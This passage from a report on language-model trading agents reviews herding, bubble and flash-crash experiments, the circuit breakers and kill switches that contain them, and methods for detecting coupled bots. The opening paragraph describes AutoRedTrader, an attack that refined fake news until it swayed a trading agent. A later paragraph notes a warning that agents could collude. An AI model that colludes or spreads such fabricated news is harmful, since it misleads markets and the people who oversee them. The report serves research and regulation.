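Less one-sided manipulation can also work. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes an experiment called AutoRedTrader that generated fake financial news and refined it according to a trading agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed the trade. If many firms' bots read the same news service, one successful fake could change many trades at once.

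### Shared text or mutual coupling?

The models in the panel were not coupled, since none of them saw another's answer or a price that another had moved. The scenario was a common driver, and the models responded to it alike because their makers had built and trained them in similar ways.

The traders in the simulated markets are mutually coupled, because every order moves the price they all see next. But the large errors came from the commentary, not the coupling, and the commentary would have misled a single trader just as well. The coupling even limited the damage, because a trader who believes the commentary has no reason to keep selling once the price has reached the false estimate. Ross and colleagues place their work closest to research on common exposure, in which one shock hits many institutions at once.

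The paper also identifies a source of agreement unrelated to language models: all the traders in a simulation start with the same portfolio, so they run out of cash or shares at similar times. To allow for this, the paper divides the error variance into a part shared by copies of one model family, a part shared by everybody in the market, and a part unique to each trader. If these made up 40%, 30% and 30%, the errors of two traders would have a correlation of 0.7 if they came from the same family and 0.3 if they came from different families. Using many model families would then remove the family part of the floor but leave the market-wide part, which includes any news that everyone reads.

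### Less herding than people

Economists usually define "herding" more narrowly, as a trader ignoring its own information and copying the others. By this definition, language models herd less than professionals do. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 financial professionals with four language models.

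The asset in this experiment is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade. In one version, the price fully reflects what each trade reveals, so copying others is never profitable. In another, the price moves less because the market maker isn't sure that anyone has information, so copying can be profitable.

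The models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. They traded or refused to trade regardless of their signal in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When they traded regardless of their signal, they went against the majority.

The reason is less reassuring. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone and ignored what the earlier trades revealed. One trader had a bad signal when the price had already fallen to 15.52. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the asset was worth 30 on average and a bargain at 15.52. But a price of 15.52 is what a trader should expect after two more bad signals than good ones. Adding a third bad signal gives

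100 × 0.3³/(0.3³ + 0.7³) = 7.3,

so the trader should have sold. Here the models avoided one mistake, copying the crowd, by making another one in common.

The models also shared at least one human habit, that of associating green with good and red with bad. Hansen and Lee originally called the signals white and blue. The results barely changed when they used green for good news and red for bad. When they swapped the two colours, the models made very few rational decisions, although the instructions explained what each colour meant. The models weren't copying each other in these cases, but a market full of such traders would still have been biased in the same direction.

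These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because traders who refuse to follow each other can still make highly correlated errors if they all misread the same information. Only errors in private signals, which differ between traders, average out.

A firm could also remove the models' reluctance to copy. When Hansen and Lee told the models that following others was the best choice, the models did so in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire. A firm that tunes a bot for profit would be trying to do something similar. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that no experiment has yet tested whether language models rely more on the crowd when a market is under stress, which is when herding would do the most harm. The four models tested were also fairly old, such as Claude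 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.

### Traders told who to be

Real firms would give their bots different instructions, which should make them less alike. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with an order book and gave eight copies of GPT-4o different roles: two each were ordinary investors, optimists, market makers and speculators. The share was worth $28. The price rose towards that value over 15 rounds when it started at $14, but stayed far too high when it started at $56.

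The traders followed their roles even when this lost them money. That probably helps explain the lopsided result, because two traders had been told that prices should be higher and none had been told they should be lower. The instructions shaped this market at least as much as the model did. Even so, Lopez-Lira warns that bots built on similar models could respond similarly to the same conditions and make a market less stable.

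In a later five-round scenario, Lopez-Lira let the traders post messages. Two "influencers" promoted the share, four "herd followers" repeated the message and bought, and the price rose from $28 to $30.80. The influencers then called the share overvalued, and the price fell back. The traders were mutually coupled through messages as well as prices, but the followers had been instructed to follow the crowd.

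Copies of one model that are given no such roles tend to trade calmly. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a type of market where people reliably produce bubbles. The models varied less in their strategies than people do and did not reliably produce large bubbles. Results from newer models in a different kind of market were less reassuring.

### Bubbles in a mixed group

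Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market that economists had earlier used with human volunteers. In each of 50 rounds, six participants forecast the next price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3, while cash earns 5% interest. The asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The participants don't trade. Instead, their forecasts set the price:

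price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

They earn more the closer their forecasts come to the actual price, and are not allowed to forecast more than 1,000.

Subtracting 60 from both sides shows that the price's gap from 60 equals the average forecast's gap from 60, divided by 1.05. If everyone expects the last gap to persist, the new gap is 0.95 times as large, and the price slowly returns to 60. A bubble grows only if the average forecast gap is more than 5% larger than the last gap.

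When all the traders in a market were copies of the same model, three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or very near 60. Five models produced bubbles, four of them in every run. The other seven did neither, but most of their forecasts were biased. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were among the most advanced models tested, so their stable prices might suggest that better models will solve the problem.

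Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Two always formed bubbles on their own, two never did but made biased forecasts, and the last two were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. In 50 runs with the same six models and no outside news, bubbles formed about half the time. Some bubbles came early, others after 25 quiet rounds, and some runs had several.

The two calm models should have made this difficult. Suppose the price is 70, a gap of 10. If two of the six participants forecast 60, the other four must forecast more than 75.75 to make the gap grow. If all six forecast the same price, it needs to be only a little over 70.50. The two calm models did raise their forecasts, because Saxena and colleagues observed prices well above 650. If those two had kept forecasting 60, the price could never have risen much above that level, even with the other four forecasting the maximum.

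To see how this happened, the researchers put one calm model at a time, GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that always forms bubbles. Both calm models began by forecasting a price of 60, earned little because the price was moving away from 60, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually. Gemini 3 Flash began to predict the other participants' forecasts and earned 536 points a round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. The two models had opposite effects on the bubbles.

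| Participants | Average rounds from start to peak | Average rounds for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Qwen3-14B and Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 6 Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 5 Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

This is clearly mutual coupling, unlike the shared errors in Ross and colleagues' panel. Each model changes its forecasts in response to prices that the others helped to set, and its new forecasts change the next price. It is also a form of strategy drift, because the models' way of forecasting changed during the run in response to the price history, without retraining. The drift is short-lived, since a new run would start again from 60.

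The experiment's scoring makes bubbles easier to sustain than in a real market, because participants earn points for predicting the price and nothing for being right about value. A trader on an exchange who thinks an asset worth 60 is selling for 600 can sell it short, which pushes the price down, whereas a participant here gains by forecasting whatever the others will. Selling short is not always easy in practice, and traders who do it too early can lose heavily, but the experiment leaves out the downward pressure it puts on prices.

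Saxena and colleagues also tested only one mixture of six different models. Markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B formed bubbles every time, so mixing models doesn't always make the outcome unpredictable. Some of the more advanced models recognised the published experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it, and this may have helped it outguess the others.

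### Retraining on prices the models helped to make

A language model's strategy can drift for longer if its maker or user retrains it on market data. The data include prices that the model's own orders have moved, so they can seem to confirm the errors behind those orders.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and every bot uses the same model, which overvalues it by $3. The bots account for part of the trading, and 35% of their error ends up in the price, which settles at $101.05. The firm that makes the model then trains a new version, using the market price as its guide to value. The new version takes over the $1.05 and adds the original $3 bias, so it overvalues the share by $4.05. The next version is wrong by $4.42, and later ones approach

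$3/(1 − 0.35) = $4.62.

The shared error has grown by 54%. The firm might not notice anything wrong, because the price rose each time the model rated the share as cheap.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a much larger model around this idea. Forecasts that push prices in the direction they predict appear accurate, an effect Meng and Chen call a "competence illusion". In their model, this illusion encourages more firms to adopt AI, and so does each manager's fear of being the only one who ignored it and did badly. Human analysts meanwhile get less practice, so a firm that wants to stop relying on AI finds that its analysts have become worse at their jobs.

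The strength of their feedback loop is

r = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between the AI systems' signals, β is the strength of the feedback and λ′ is price impact. Extreme losses are then 1/(1 − r) times as large as they would be without AI. This is the same formula as for the hypothetical trend-following bots, with r as the loop gain. Meng and Chen estimate r at between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54.

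Puzzlingly, the formula has price impact in the denominator, so the loop gets stronger when orders move the price less. An ordinary loop through prices, such as forced selling by funds, gets stronger when orders move the price more. Meng and Chen describe a fall in λ as a loss of market depth, but they also define λ as the inverse of depth, so a fall would mean a deeper market. Their claim that risk accelerates as AI spreads depends on this term.

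Retraining is also mostly absent from the equations. The feedback term moves the asset's fundamental value a fraction β of the way towards its price. This can happen in a market with no AI, for example when a company's shares fall and it finds it harder to borrow. Meng and Chen describe in words how retrained systems would then produce more pessimistic signals, but β doesn't measure this. They estimate β at 0.28 from how slowly the gap between prices and analysts' estimates closes, but concede that the gap could also close slowly because investors sensibly take time to learn.

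### Who was using AI?

The data are least informative about AI itself. Meng and Chen use the same kind of quarterly holdings filings as Gualdi and colleagues, and these don't record how an institution chose its shares. Meng and Chen instead count how many company filings of all kinds mention terms such as "artificial intelligence", a number that rose from 196 in 2013 to 7,648 in 2020. The increase shows that companies were talking about AI much more, but it is a poor guide to how many fund managers were trading with it.

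Portfolios became somewhat more alike. On a scale from 0 (no holdings in common) to 1 (identical portfolios), the average similarity between two institutions rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 in the years up to 2022. But index funds also grew over this period, and a few technology companies came to make up more of the market. Either change could produce a rise of this size. Portfolios were also more similar in years with more mentions of AI, but we would expect that correlation because both were increasing.

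To get closer to cause and effect, Meng and Chen try to predict which institutions would have been most receptive to AI. Their main measure is the share of each institution's early portfolio that was in the 50 most widely held securities, multiplied by the average similarity among all other institutions' portfolios. Both parts measure how conventional portfolios were, and neither measures AI use directly. Meng and Chen control for index investing and very large companies and run several further checks, but they describe the result as suggestive evidence and not a definitive causal claim.

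The estimate that 70% of institutions use AI has a similar problem, because Meng and Chen derive it from the trend towards similar portfolios. If something else caused that trend, φ is wrong and so is the multiplier. With their estimates for φ, ρ and β, r falls between 0.15 and 0.35 only if λ′ is between about 0.34 and 0.78. The range of 1.18 to 1.54 is best read as the model's result under these assumptions. It can't be a measurement of language-model trading, because the main data end in 2022, before most firms had access to capable language models.

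One of Meng and Chen's results points more specifically to shared errors. If AI users make the same mistakes in calm and stressful periods, the differences between their returns should stay about the same in a crisis. If borrowing is the main problem, those differences should widen as funds sell at different speeds. Meng and Chen find that the differences barely changed among institutions they classify as AI users, but grew by 41% among the others. The sample included few crises, though, and the test still relies on knowing which institutions used AI.

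Better evidence would have to come from records of which model each bot was running and when it changed. Ren and colleagues note that researchers now train some language models directly on trading rewards, which brings the retraining loop closer to practice. They also point out that vendors update the models they host, so the version making a firm's trades may not be the one the firm tested. Such an update could change the behaviour of many firms' bots on the same day. This would be strategy drift through a loop only if the vendor had trained the new version on prices the bots had helped to make. Otherwise the update would be a common driver, although the two could look the same in the trading records.

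## Hundreds of language-model agents in one falling market

The bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' experiment took several rounds to build. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied crashes, which develop faster. They simulated hundreds of agents (trading bots that use a language model for each decision) that all held the same share when bad news or heavy selling hit it. A few hundred agents could cause a crash or make an existing one much worse. Simple automatic brakes prevented both, but the trading pause that US exchanges use for single shares did little.

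### How three models trade one position

Wang and Saxena first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash make decisions. Each model was given 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. In every description, the model owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions varied the company, the price change over the last five minutes (from −6% to +6%), and whether the model had just bought its shares or was 3% down on them. Half also included a false, unsourced report of serious trouble at the company.

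After the false report, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and it was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena also gave the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. After one from 2013, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of the replies in which it didn't sell mentioned the original incident or called the report a hoax. When they replaced one person's name with a job title, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently sold less often with the name included because it recalled the hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

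### The simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a share worth $100 throughout. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times as much when the price has been volatile. Value traders, who know what the share is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides whether to trade every four minutes, about how long one popular agent program takes to make a decision. The agents decide at different moments, and buy or sell with the probabilities measured earlier. Wang and Saxena varied the number of agents from 0 to 800 and ran each setting 50 times. They counted a fall to at least 5% below value as a flash crash.

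After ten minutes, one of three shocks arrives: the false headline, a small seller or a large seller. The small seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is too low, so they match the seller when the price is 200/80 = $2.50 too low, and the price should fall about 2.5%. In the simulation without agents, it fell 2.6%. The large seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, and the price fell 9.2%, which Wang and Saxena treat as the size of the 2010 crash.

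### One headline, hundreds of sales

Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, it set off a flash crash in only 2% of runs, but that share rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. With 400 agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models made the decisions. The average fall was about 9.6%.

Those 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the small seller sold, but they move the price much more because they sell faster. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents, and they all decide within four minutes, so DeepSeek agents sell about 467 shares a second. Selling at that rate would by itself keep the price about 5.8% too low. The rest of the drop probably comes from orders that happen to arrive close together, and from price impact growing as the price swings. When Wang and Saxena kept price impact constant, 200 agents no longer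 caused any crashes, but 400 still caused one every time.

A DeepSeek or Gemini agent sells after reading the headline whatever the price has done, so the headline is a common driver. Early sales create some feedback by reducing the market's liquidity, which makes later sales move the price further, but the agents' decisions don't depend on it. Wang and Saxena also ran a version in which Luna itself made each decision in the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that earlier sales had moved. With 200 agents, 9 of 10 runs crashed, the same as with the fixed probabilities.

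Varying the agents' timing or personalities raised the number needed for a crash. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Giving DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities cut the crash rate from 92% to 4% with 200 agents, but made no difference with 400. Mixing the three models hardly helped, since all three sell in response to the headline.

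### Selling into other agents' sales

The agents receive no news in the other two shocks, so they can react only to the price and their own losses. Luna's agents do nothing. DeepSeek's agents start selling when they lose money, and their sales cause losses for other agents, which may then sell too. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fall caused by the small seller grew from 2.6% to 6.7% on average, and the fall caused by the large seller grew from 9.2% to 17.3%.

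This is a feedback loop, but it doesn't account for all of the extra fall. A drop of 9.2% would have made many DeepSeek agents sell even if no other agent had traded, so the large seller is also partly a common driver. The published results don't separate this effect from the feedback.

The loop also weakens as it runs. The first 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the large seller's crash by 4.6 percentage points, the next 200 by 3.5, and the next 400 by 6.4, or 3.2 per 200. The effect per agent probably shrank because an agent that has sold its 300 shares has nothing left to sell. With the hypothetical trend-following bots, each addition did more damage than the last.

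When the same 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, the fall grew from 9.2% to 35.9%, because the agents sold more before value traders could buy.

### Which brakes work

Wang and Saxena then tested several brakes. These are the average deepest falls with DeepSeek's decisions.

| | False headline | Small seller | Large seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
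| 400 agents, no brakes | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, stops the price from moving more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. No pause occurred in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the average falls along with the price. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $94 over four minutes, its five-minute average is $97.60 and the lower limit is 5% below that, at $92.72. Trading continues even though the price is 6% below value. The pause of May 2010, by contrast, followed a plunge that took about a second. The large seller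 triggered about two pauses per run, but the agents' orders waited and went through afterwards.

The automatic freeze reacts much sooner. It blocks new orders from agents for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations of its usual one-minute change. With the model's figures, that threshold is roughly 16 cents. One agent's sale lowers the price by at least 12 cents, so two sales close together can trigger the freeze. It takes effect without a language model's response, and value traders can still buy during it, whereas an exchange pause stops everyone.

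A brake this sensitive causes false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. The Gemini agents were halted more often because their purchases after small dips move the price more.

The loss limit halts an agent once it has lost 3% of a full position. It works well against the two sellers because DeepSeek agents mostly sell when they are losing money. It works less well against the headline, which makes agents sell before they have lost anything. The price is already down about 3% by the time the limit halts the rest, and 6% of runs with the headline still crashed.

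A loss limit must stop the agent from trading, as a kill switch does, without selling its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the whole position after a 3% loss, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale could trigger others, as with private investors' stop-loss orders in May 2010. This feedback loop is the clearest in the study and doesn't require a language model. The agents also sold immediately instead of at their next decision. If all 400 agents sold within one second, even the calm-market price impact would lower the price by $48.

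Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8% to test whether a halt would trap investors when a fall in price was justified. Without brakes, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

These results depend on value traders who always know what the share is worth and never run out of money. In a real crash, buyers may leave too, and a freeze on agents would not bring them back. Every agent in these tests also had the same brakes. A firm whose agent could still sell while its rivals' agents were frozen might get a better price, which gives each firm a reason to leave its own brakes off.

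Regulators require some safeguards for ordinary trading bots. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European firms must have a kill switch that can cancel all of a bot's unfilled orders. Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 published designs for language-model agents describes a way to halt trading without input from the model. None of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research programs with no connection to a broker, so a firm that used one could add the limits itself. But a credit limit would not stop hundreds of customers from selling shares they already own.

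### Varied opinions, identical risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether using a wider range of models could prevent crashes caused by agents acting alike. In its simulation of AI-managed portfolios, the wider range did nothing to prevent falls in the whole market.

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, but their opinions are correlated about as strongly as Ross and colleagues found for real language models. Each agent divides a client's money among 20 shares and cash. Under automatic risk rules, half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them after a 15% loss. When agents managed 5% of the market, they pushed the average share price down by more than about 1.4% in only 1% of five-day periods.

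| Change | Effect on these falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers instead of one dominant one | about 0 |
| Opinions tailored more to each client | +3% to +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Agents' daily trading capped when it is heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The agents' opinions of companies have little effect on the average share price because they mostly move money between shares. An agent that prefers one company sells shares in another to buy it. A risk rule makes an agent sell all its shares at once, which pushes the average down.

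Tailored opinions even made the falls slightly worse. This follows from Kohli's assumption that a share's price moves with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose agents with similar opinions have bought 4 units of one share and sold 4 of another. The first price is up by 2 and the second is down by 2, so the average hasn't changed. If a risk rule now sells 1 unit of each, the imbalances become 3 and −5, the price moves become +1.73 and −2.24, and the average falls by 0.25. If the agents' opinions had varied and their trades in each share had cancelled out beforehand, the same sales would have lowered the average by 1. When Kohli made price impact proportional to the imbalance instead, the estimated benefit of similar opinions nearly disappeared.

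Using several providers did help when a false report reached only one of them. A false report at a provider with 80% of the agents lowered prices by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it was at one of ten providers with equal shares. When the same false report reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2% under both splits. Wang and Saxena's headline also reached every provider, which is why mixing models did so little there.

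The agents sold in sync mostly because they all measured the same volatility in the same way, and most of that volatility came from events the agents didn't cause. Kohli estimated the loop gain at only 0.06, enough to make a price move about 6% larger, even in an extreme version with risk rules for everyone, proportional price impact and agents managing 20% of the market. Giving clients different settings works so well because they then respond to the shared signal at different times.

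Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 40% fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before prices reached the bottom. The simulation has no arbitrageurs or other traders who might anticipate the agents' sales. Such traders could make the falls smaller or larger.

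### How many agents are trading?

Agents manage far less than 10% of the market. The broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026, with what it called built-in safety controls (Robinhood, 2026). According to The Information, an agent can trade with the money in a dedicated account without a person approving each order. Customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. Wang and Saxena put the number at over 150,000 by September.

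The accounts are small, averaging roughly $1,700 each. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, puts their total value at more than $250 million, or about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said use was accelerating and customers could now run an agent inside the app without outside tools.

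Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, only about 1% of the number of agent accounts at Robinhood, can crash a market five times as deep as their main simulated one. But each simulated agent starts with $30,000 of shares, about 18 times the average Robinhood agent account. Together, the 1,500 agents would hold $45 million of one company's shares, equal to 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. For now, a crash of this kind is much more plausible in the shares of a small company than a large one.

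Other brokers are adding agents. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com, eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as offering related services. It does not list older brokers such as Schwab.

Professional firms are more cautious about giving agents control. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms surveyed, 80% used agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms that let agents trade freely could be even lower.

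### What the Bank of England has concluded

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech in May 2024 on how firms' AI models might endanger financial stability (Hall, 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*). The committee watches for threats to the British financial system. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that he named herding as something to monitor.

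The same parliamentary committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter published in April 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), she said the Bank was already running simulations and would test AI agents for herding.

That June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in stressed markets. Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Wang and Saxena's results support a narrower switch that stops only the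 agents, since a market-wide halt also stops anyone willing to buy. Exchanges or brokers would need to know which orders come from agents to use a narrower switch.

By November 2026 Hall's warnings were more specific. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. This is consistent with the earlier assessment, which concerned the risk in 2025, when far fewer agents were trading.

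Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and warned that reliance on common technologies and providers was linking financial firms more closely. According to Business Quarter, the committee thinks the use of agents in critical financial functions is still limited, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on Project Logos, which puts language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which design features cause herding.

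## How to tell a collective from bots reacting to the same news

Researchers who simulate a market can switch off one bot, or change the news it reads, and watch what the others do. Investigators of a real market usually have only records of prices and trades, in which a hundred bots selling on the same headline can look just like a hundred bots reacting to each other's sales. Statistical tests can rule out some explanations, but rerunning the bots with one of them changed gives much better evidence. Even proof of a feedback loop would not show whether the group behaves like an agent in its own right.

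### Allowing for the news

If two bots react only to the news, their trades should have nothing in common beyond what the news explains. A partial correlation checks this. It is

(r − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where r is the correlation between the two bots' trades, and a and b are each bot's correlation with the news. The product ab is the correlation that the news would produce by itself.

Suppose two bots each correlate at 0.9 with the news, so the product of those correlations is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the bots correlate at 0.8 with each other, their partial correlation, controlling for the news, is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, and almost no link remains. If they correlate at 0.95, the partial correlation is (0.95 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.74, and this news can't be the whole explanation.

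Two unconnected bots can still show a partial correlation after controlling for the news if they share a second driver that the investigator didn't measure, or if the investigator measured the news badly. For example, two such bots might each correlate at 0.9 with the news, and so at 0.81 with each other. The investigator scores the headlines by computer, and the scores correlate at only 0.9 with the news as the bots read it. Each bot then correlates at 0.81 with the scores, and the partial correlation between the bots, controlling for the scores, is 0.45. The test can also miss a real link, for example if one bot reacts a second after the other or only during a steep fall.

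Controlling for prices is harder than controlling for news, because the bots both react to prices and move them. Suppose A's purchases push the price up and B buys because it rose. If A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with the price and 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for the price is zero, even though A influences B through the price.

The same calculation can make unlinked traders appear linked. Suppose A, B and a third trader send independent random orders of similar size, and the price moves by their total. A and B are uncorrelated, but each correlates at about 0.58 with the price, so their partial correlation controlling for price is −0.5. It is negative because if the price rose while A was selling, B was probably buying.

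It helps to use the last price each bot could have seen before sending its order, not the price afterwards. But the bots' earlier orders also helped set that price, so a loop that has been running for a while can still go undetected.

### Changing one bot

An investigator can test for coupling directly by replaying the episode with one bot removed. This requires the bots' programs and a simulated exchange where they can run together, not just a recording to run them against. If bots A and B respond only to the news, removing A leaves B's orders unchanged. If removing A changes B's orders but removing B doesn't change A's, the coupling is one-way. If removing either bot changes the other's orders, the coupling is mutual.

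If delaying A's orders by 50 milliseconds also delays B's by 50 milliseconds, B is probably following A or the price moves that A causes. The investigator can also replace A with a recording of its own orders, which keeps A's effect on the price but stops A from reacting. If disturbances that used to grow now die out, A's reactions were part of the feedback loop that made them grow.

Bots that trade the same asset will nearly always show some coupling, because removing any one of them changes the price a little. The size of the effect therefore matters more than whether there is one. Among the hypothetical trend-following bots, for example, removing one of eleven cuts the final price move from $100 to $10.

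Language models make replays harder to interpret because they can give different outputs for the same input. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most advanced models were 50–96% repeatable. Much smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable, but only 20–42% accurate.

Suppose a bot makes the same decision 80% of the time when a situation is replayed. In a replay of 100 separate decisions, about 20 will change even if the investigator alters nothing. If 28 change after another bot is removed, the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 decisions, 280 changes instead of the expected 200 would be convincing evidence that removing the bot had an effect. Each replayed decision has to start from its original recorded situation, because otherwise one chance difference alters the prices on which every later decision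 is based.

### Looking for information flow

Investigators who can't rerun the bots can still learn something from the order in which the bots acted. Transfer entropy measures how much bot A's past actions help predict bot B's next action when B's own past actions are already known. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose A buys or sells at random, and B copies A's previous order 90% of the time. B's own past doesn't help predict its next order, so the uncertainty about that order is 1 bit. Knowing A's last order reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero, which correctly suggests that A leads.

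A common cause can produce the same result, though. If both bots trade on the same headline and A receives it first over a faster connection, A's orders will predict B's without influencing them. The investigator has to allow for the news here too, including when each bot received it.

Ordinal synchronisation is a related method that compares the order of values and ignores their size. López and Mansilla (2021) applied it in *Ordinal Synchronization and Typical States in High-Frequency Digital Markets* to about 540 million records of automated trades in 24 US stocks over a year from March 2018. They averaged prices over five seconds and ranked each run of five successive price changes from lowest to highest, which gives 120 possible patterns. For each pair of stocks, they then found the rearrangement that turns one stock's pattern into the other's. A pair scores close to 1 if the same few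 rearrangements keep recurring, because you can then infer a lot about one stock's pattern from the other's, and 0 if all 120 are equally common.

The method is worse at detecting series that move in opposite directions. If every pattern is equally common, two series that always move in exactly opposite directions score only about 0.43, because different patterns need different rearrangements to reverse them.

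López and Mansilla found a long period in which a few stocks, above all Citigroup, were central to the synchronisation, and another in which it was spread more evenly across stocks. Three days were also unusually predictable. Judging by their positions in the year, they seem to be 3 July, 23 November and 24 December 2018, when US exchanges closed three hours early. A short day has 2,520 five-second intervals instead of 4,680, and patterns in a smaller sample tend to look more orderly than they are. The shorter hours may therefore explain the predictability of these days better than the algorithms do.

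The study compares stocks, not bots. López and Mansilla offer no economic explanation for the two periods, and news about banks or interest rates could have synchronised the prices. To apply the method to bots, an investigator would need to know which program placed each order.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

A third approach is to test whether a group's behaviour contains information that no single member reveals. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes this as a test of whether an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. It divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into three kinds of information: redundant, which either source provides; unique, which only one provides; and synergistic, which is available only from both together.

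Suppose the outcome is whether a price jumps in the next second, which happens half the time.

| Situation | Bits from A alone | Bits from B alone | Bits from both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are clones, and the price jumps when they trade | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |
| The price jumps when A trades, whatever B does | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique to A |
| A and B trade at random, and the price jumps when exactly one of them trades | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergistic |

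In the last row, each bot's record looks unrelated to the price, so a search for one guilty bot would find nothing.

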